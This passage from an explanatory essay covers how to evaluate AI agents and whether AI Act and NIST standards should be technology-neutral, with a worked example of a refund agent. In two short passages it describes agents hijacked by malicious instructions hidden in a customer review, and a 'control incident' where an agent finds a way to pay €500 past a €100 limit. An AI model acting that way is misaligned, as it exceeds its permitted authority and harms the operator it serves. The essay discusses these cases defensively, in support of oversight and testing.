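Guidance on such evaluations is still at an early stage. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST asked for comments by 31 March 2026 on a first draft of AI 800-2, which covers only language models. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) from Singapore's AI safety institute does not cover how to interpret results. The shop therefore has to decide for itself whether a 9-point drop is acceptable.

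### When the model acts

Suppose the shop connects the model to tools for looking up orders and issuing refunds. The model now reads a complaint, finds the order, checks the date, issues the refund and writes to the customer. It is now an agent, and a bad output can cost the shop money before anyone reads it.

Errors also build up over the steps. If each step succeeds 98% of the time and nothing corrects a failure, a five-step task succeeds about 90% of the time and a 20-step task about 67%. This is only a rough guide, because real agents sometimes repair their mistakes, and an early mistake can cause later ones. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* reports that the Information Technology Industry Council, an industry association, warned that highly capable models can fail unpredictably at basic tasks and set off a chain of errors in automated work.

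The evaluator can no longer judge the system by its text. Suppose the refund tool pays €40 but its confirmation arrives late, so the agent tries again. The customer receives €80, along with a polite message that looks accurate and mentions a refund of €40. The message passes all three criteria in the rubric, and the error shows only in the shop's accounts. A test therefore has to check the final state of the accounts, using a copy of the shop's systems where no real money moves.

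A late confirmation is also a perturbation. An evaluator changes a classifier's input once, at the start, but an agent receives new inputs after each action, so the evaluator also has to test how the agent handles slow tools, missing orders and unexpected date formats at different points in the task.

Consistency also matters more for agents. Suppose two agents each attempt ten cases five times. The first always succeeds on eight cases and always fails on the other two. The second succeeds four times out of five on every case. Both succeed 80% of the time. A shop using the first agent can send the two difficult kinds of case to its staff and leave the rest to the agent, but it can't predict when the second agent will fail.

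Evaluators have only begun to standardise this work. Singapore AISI excludes evaluations of agents because they raise further questions about reliability, the software around the model and the isolated test environment. It refers readers to NIST AI 800-2 and other documents. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) offers NIST the researchers' findings on agent reliability for that draft.

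### Standards work on agents in 2026

*Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes a programme on agents that NIST began in February 2026. The programme supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols that let agents work with other systems, and research on security and identity. Most of the work so far concerns security and compatibility, so the shop cannot yet use it to decide how often a refund agent may fail.

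NIST first asked the public for information on the security of agents, including threats, ways to assess an agent's security, and whether operators can monitor or restrict the environment in which it runs, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices*. One concern is hijacking, in which an agent follows malicious instructions in material it reads. If a review contained such instructions, a classifier might mislabel it, but an agent that handles refunds might pay someone.

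Agent identity is a separate subject. If the accounts show only that "the shop" issued a refund, nobody can tell whether an employee or the agent did it, or who authorised it. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), a blog post from 27 October rather than a standard, continues a NIST series on how to identify agents and control what they may do.

The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA give more concrete advice, though for much more powerful systems, in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The agencies say the practices may also suit companies that deploy such agents. They define an agent as a system that can interact with an environment and act towards a goal on its own, typically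 with at least one generative model and software that gives it tools. This definition is based on what the system can do and how its parts fit together, and does not specify a model architecture.

The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break its operator's limits. Suppose the refund agent may pay up to €100 and finds a way to pay €500. This could be a control incident if nobody instructed the agent to do it, but not if the agent was following an adversary's instruction, such as one a customer hid in a review. The shop loses the same amount in both cases but has to look for different causes, and it can't tell the cases apart without a record of everything the agent read and did.

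The practices include giving an agent only the access it needs, stating the limits of its task, watching for unexpected activity and being able to stop it quickly. Several of these can be applied without measuring the model's robustness. The shop can put the €100 limit into the refund tool's code, like the bank's €10,000 limit on automatic loans. The shop would also need a limit on the total paid to each customer, because the agent could otherwise pay the same customer €100 five times.

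## Should standards be neutral about technology?

Many regulators want standards to set technology-neutral requirements, which apply to any model, just as a €100 limit in the refund tool's code does. As in ISO/IEC's performance principle, these requirements set a result and leave the technique to the developer. For example, a neutral standard would require a system to "miss no more than 1% of pedestrians in rain" rather than require developers to "prove the robustness of every convolutional network".

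The argument for neutral wording has four premises:

1. Harm depends on how people use a system, not on the technique inside it.
2. Lists of techniques go out of date.
3. If a rule names a technique, developers can escape the rule by relabelling their system.
4. Developers can meet a general requirement with evidence that suits their own technique.

Requirements should therefore not name architectures.

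The first three premises are reasons to avoid naming techniques. The fourth implies that assessors lose nothing when a standard leaves them unnamed. If the fourth is false, a neutral requirement may be fair to every developer but impossible to check.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) formally asks CEN and CENELEC for the AI Act's standards. The Commission calls harmonised standards "technology-neutral and performance-based" and says this helps companies compete on equal terms. In an annex, it also asks for "technology-based, process-based or methodology-based" specifications, with objectively verifiable criteria where applicable. The two passages are compatible if neutrality applies to the required result and the specifications describe ways to reach or check it, though the Commission doesn't say whether it means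 this.

### Harm and technique

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that regulators should choose which AI systems to regulate based on the systems' function and consequences. A rule based on technique leaves out systems that cause the same harm using other techniques, which is also the objection to excluding logistic regression from the AI Act.

Rules based on intended use are difficult to apply to general-purpose models, because their suppliers can't list every use. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act classified systems by intended purpose and had no rules for such models. Legislators added them after ChatGPT and similar products spread in late 2022. France, Germany and Italy objected to stricter duties for the largest models, arguing that the Act should regulate applications of AI and not the technology. DOT Europe, an association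 of internet companies, signed a similar statement. *Technology neutrality as a way to future proof regulation*, an academic article on the Act, concludes that this departure from neutrality significantly improved the law's scope and its ability to cope with new technology.

However, the rules for general-purpose models don't name an architecture. They depend on the range of tasks a model can perform and the computation used to train it. The first premise therefore has to cover capabilities as well as use, but the conclusion about architectures still holds.

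Technique also affects how a system can fail. A program that consists of hand-written rules, for example, has no training data to poison. Article 15 of the AI Act deals with this by naming types of attack, including data poisoning and adversarial examples, and requiring providers of high-risk systems to have measures against them "where appropriate". The developer of a rule-based program can therefore explain why poisoning is irrelevant, while the developer of a trained model has to address it whatever the architecture.

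### Lists and revisions

There is good evidence that lists of techniques go out of date. ISO/IEC 23053 came out five years after researchers introduced transformers, but it had no heading for them. EU legislators dropped such a list from the AI Act before adopting it.

Standards committees also take a long time to correct omissions. *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes exceptional measures that the two organisations adopted in October 2025 to speed up their work. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. If a draft does well enough in the public enquiry to skip the formal vote, the committee will address the enquiry comments only in the next version. A technique missing from the draft could therefore stay out of the standard until that version,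 even if someone pointed out the omission during the enquiry.

Neutral wording can also go out of date, as the 2021 proposal's focus on intended purpose did. A phrase such as "state of the art" remains usable for longer, but its meaning changes as methods improve. The European Commission defines it as accepted good practice, which does not necessarily include experimental research. Developers have to look elsewhere to find out which methods are accepted.

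This premise therefore supports putting lists where committees can revise them easily, but it doesn't show that standards should have no lists.

### Changing the label

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* illustrates the third premise with EU legislation on genetically modified organisms. Rules tied to a technique can encourage what Dan Burk calls "perverse innovations", which comply with the wording of a law but defeat its purpose.

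Neural networks make this kind of evasion easy. A convolution moves a small filter across an image and calculates a weighted sum at each position. A 3 × 3 filter has nine weights and produces 676 outputs from a 28 × 28-pixel image. A developer can write the same calculation as a fully connected layer with 676 × 784, or 529,984, weights, all but 6,084 of which are zero. The network gives the same answers apart from rounding, but a rule for convolutional networks, read literally, no longer applies to it.

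Companies can try to evade neutral rules too. A supplier of software that ranks job applicants might describe it as a tool for "organising applications", because the AI Act relies on the purpose the provider states. But the supplier would then have to stop advertising the ranking, and an authority could compare the description with how customers use the software. By contrast, a network rewritten to evade a rule about architecture needs only more memory.

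A system's task is harder to relabel than its architecture, since a system that writes letters does so whatever it is called. The risk of relabelling is therefore a reason to avoid clauses for convolutional networks or transformers, but little reason to avoid clauses for text generation or computer vision.

### Evidence for each technique

Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow (2023) defend a version of the fourth premise in *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, a study for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They argue that AI is essentially software, so general security and quality standards can apply to it if developers get guidance on how to use them. For example, existing quality standards cover data manipulation but don't mention data poisoning. Guidance could explain that poisoning is a form of manipulation and that the existing measures work against it to some extent.

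The same study, written while the AI Act was still a draft, also describes the limits of this approach. An organisation can comply with the general standards ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001 without anyone examining a particular AI system. Bezombes and colleagues found that existing standards didn't fully cover the metrics and tests that machine learning requires. They considered some techniques too immature to standardise, including ways to validate systems that keep learning.

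Adam Leon Smith makes the same point about the AI Act in a blog post, where he writes that the regulator wants standards in areas with "no existing state of the art". This creates a conflict within the Commission's request, which requires CEN and CENELEC to provide verifiable criteria where applicable and to reflect accepted good practice, even though the only available methods for some techniques are experimental.

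A hypothetical example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a standard requires "adequate accuracy under foreseeable changes in the input", and two assessors examine the same large vision transformer built to read X-rays.

| | First assessor | Second assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Change tested | X-rays from another hospital | The most damaging small change to each X-ray |
| Result | Accuracy falls from 94% to 92% | The diagnosis changes on 30% of X-rays |
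| Decision | Pass | Fail |

Neither side has misread the requirement. For a small ReLU network, a proof might settle whether a small change to an X-ray can alter the diagnosis, but not whether a deliberate change is "foreseeable", so part of the disagreement is unrelated to architecture.

*Lost in Vagueness* describes a real case of the same problem, involving two convolutional networks that detect disease. Researchers tested one, which detects kidney cancer in tissue images, against six kinds of deliberate attack. Others trained the second to recognise signs of tuberculosis on X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. Both teams compared how well their network separated the classes before and after a change, but they chose different changes because they were concerned about different threats. A clause on convolutional networks therefore wouldn't have told an assessor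 which test to require.

The AI Act's duty to mark generated content has a similar gap. Under Article 50(2), the marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. According to *Transparency as Architecture* (2026), a provider can't tell from the law alone whether a watermark is good enough, because the Act doesn't define how to measure any of these four qualities. One assessor might test whether an image watermark survives compression, while another might test whether it survives cropping.

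Naming a technique in a standard doesn't create a missing test, as defenders of neutral wording can point out. If a clause headed "Large transformers" required only "adequate robustness", it would be as hard to check as the general version. But a committee that had to write the clause would at least discover that it had no method to put there. ISO/IEC TR 5469 makes such gaps visible with Class III, which covers AI with no known set of sufficient safety methods. A neutral standard could do the same by stating what the developer must do when no accepted method exists, such as restrict the system's use or add a conventional safeguard.

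Some of the missing guidance concerns values rather than techniques. Whether a missed tumour is worse than ten false alarms, for example, is partly an ethical question. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) says that European standards committees typically avoid such questions, and that the planned technical reports on vision and language will probably leave them open too. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* goes further, arguing that no technical standard can certify compliance with fundamental rights, because deciding whether a right has been violated depends too much on context and requires a court's judgement.

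The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation that represents a civil society view, objects that the AI Act effectively delegates political decisions to standards bodies. It says JTC 21's standards deal with procedures and documentation, and suggests that a benchmarking institute could add more substantive standards. Replacing neutral wording with names of architectures would not answer this criticism, because it is about what the requirements contain.

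The fourth premise holds when assessors have an accepted method and know which changes and limits to apply. Without these, a developer can produce evidence for a general requirement, but nobody can say whether the evidence is enough.

### General requirements with specific test methods

A middle position is to keep the requirement neutral and put the test methods for different techniques in annexes or separate documents. For instance, a hypothetical neutral requirement might be to state which input changes matter, set a limit on how much performance may drop under them, and show that the system stays within that limit.

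| System | Method in the annex |
|---|---|
| Small ReLU network | Attempt a proof for each test input and report how many attempts were inconclusive |
| Group of decision trees | Calculate a guaranteed radius and compare it with the largest expected sensor error |
| Classifier too large for a proof | Use randomized smoothing with a stated number of samples, or run targeted tests |
| System that writes text | Compare replies to original and reworded requests, and have people check the scoring |
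| Anything else | Justify another method to an independent reviewer and restrict use until the reviewer accepts it |

Without the last row, the annex would become a closed list, and an assessor might reject a better method only because the committee hadn't heard of it. The row for text depends on the task, so it would apply to any architecture.

Several authors support a layered design, though they divide the layers differently. Galisai (2026), in a white paper on European AI standards, wants horizontal standards to define the process and the structure of the evidence, and sector profiles to set thresholds and acceptance criteria. Bezombes and colleagues also want sector standards to build on horizontal ones. The Joint Research Centre wants general criteria for choosing robustness measures and metrics, with references to other documents for detailed guidance on particular types of system.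 It does not expect an exhaustive catalogue of techniques. It also tells committees to take modern AI architectures fully into account, which they can do without writing a separate requirement for each.

*Lost in Vagueness* doubts that standards can be both as general and as specific as the Joint Research Centre wants. It proposes domain-specific standards under the horizontal ones, and a repository of good practices and benchmarks that providers could suggest additions to. The paper also criticises robustness standards for treating all neural networks alike. This criticism is too strong for Part 2 of ISO/IEC 24029, which already resembles the middle position because it combines common duties with separate proof techniques.

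The European Commission leaves room for this approach. Standards may include specifications for particular sectors and must at least offer a range of technical solutions for developers to choose from. The Commission also wants accuracy metrics for certain systems, where justified, given their intended purpose. It makes no similar request for robustness, where the choice of method depends more on architecture.

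If JTC 21 put its test methods in a separate technical report, a developer who followed them would gain no presumption of conformity from that report. Under the Commission's request, committees can't claim that a clause covers legal requirements if it only refers to another standard that addresses them. Committees also have to avoid chains of references. JTC 21 is preparing an overview of how its standards fit together, but StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes it as purely informative, with no guidance or requirements.

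Committees have to choose between legal force and fast updates. Test methods in a binding annex can support a presumption of conformity, but updating them requires revising the standard. The repository in *Lost in Vagueness* could change much faster, but providers' contributions to it would only be informative. One compromise is to put stable methods, such as exact verification of small networks, in the annex and keep newer ones in the repository until there is enough experience with them.

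*Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*, a position paper from the German digital industry association Bitkom, calls for standards to use existing industry practices wherever possible and for a 24-month extension of the deadlines for high-risk systems. Legislators have since granted shorter extensions. Existing practices could supply material for the annexes, but a common practice isn't necessarily a good test. If every supplier tested only with clean images, a standard that adopted this practice would leave the same gap in testing.

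### Consistency between assessors

Evidence on how assessors apply general requirements would help settle the argument. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published trial in which several assessors independently checked the same real AI system against a harmonised standard for the AI Act. Most of these standards are still drafts, and the duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet.

The closest evidence comes from *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), which compared legal experts' judgements of 120 excerpts of technical documentation. A language model wrote the excerpts for fictional high-risk systems, such as credit scoring and exam monitoring. Each excerpt concerned one of five articles of the AI Act. The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards violations.

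Six people with legal training, including students and qualified lawyers, served as raters. Three of them rated each excerpt for the probability of compliance, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Marino and colleagues call this moderate and too low for strong conclusions.

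Much of the variation came from two people, one unusually strict and the other unusually lenient. Without them, alpha would have been 0.786. Training or calibration might therefore improve consistency without changes to the requirements.

Average disagreement was highest for Article 10, on data, and Article 15, which includes robustness. This fits the objection that general robustness requirements are hard to check. But the most extreme disagreement was over risk management under Article 9, where the three ratings for a credit-scoring system were 1, 5 and 5, so the problem isn't limited to requirements whose evidence depends on architecture.

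The experiment is a limited test of conformity assessment. The experts judged short, invented documents against the law itself, with no harmonised standard to follow and no system to test. They were lawyers and law students, whereas assessing robustness also requires engineers. The study didn't compare general requirements with technique-specific ones, so it can't show whether an annex would have brought the ratings closer together.

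Marino and colleagues also gave the task to ten language models. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts' median rating on all but 7 of the 120 excerpts. o3 mini was more lenient than the median on 54% of the excerpts. When the experts disagree with each other, agreement with their median is weak evidence that a rating is right.

Automated questionnaires are less consistent. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) studied 12 online tools. They entered six scenarios, including a recruitment system and a spam filter, into eight of the tools and analysed the 48 reports. The shortcomings they found across the tools included inconsistent and irreproducible results. The tools covered the Act's risk categories better than its requirements for data, robustness and cybersecurity, and their recommendations often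 repeated a legal duty without explaining how to meet it. These findings concern simple tools, so professional assessors may do better.

Research on audits provides little help in deciding whether standards should be neutral about technology. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviews publications on audits of AI within larger systems. More than 66% of the audits are concepts or proposals, fewer than 5% of the publications refer to an established standard or certification, and over half don't specify the auditor's role. In US aviation, by contrast, outside auditors must complete training in a specific quality management standard.

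Standards for assessors could reduce some of the inconsistency. In 2023, Bezombes and colleagues found no standard that adequately covered the skills of people who audit, test and certify AI systems. They warned that unqualified bodies could make bad assessments and distort the market. The Joint Research Centre expects the AI Act's standards to include criteria for assessors' competence, whether they work for the provider or an outside body.

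Researchers could test the fourth premise directly by giving several qualified assessors the same systems and the same general requirement, and giving half of them test methods for each technique. If the assessors in that half agreed with one another more often than those in the other half, that would support using annexes. If those assessors still chose different input changes, they would need a clearer description of the system's domain and the threats it faces.
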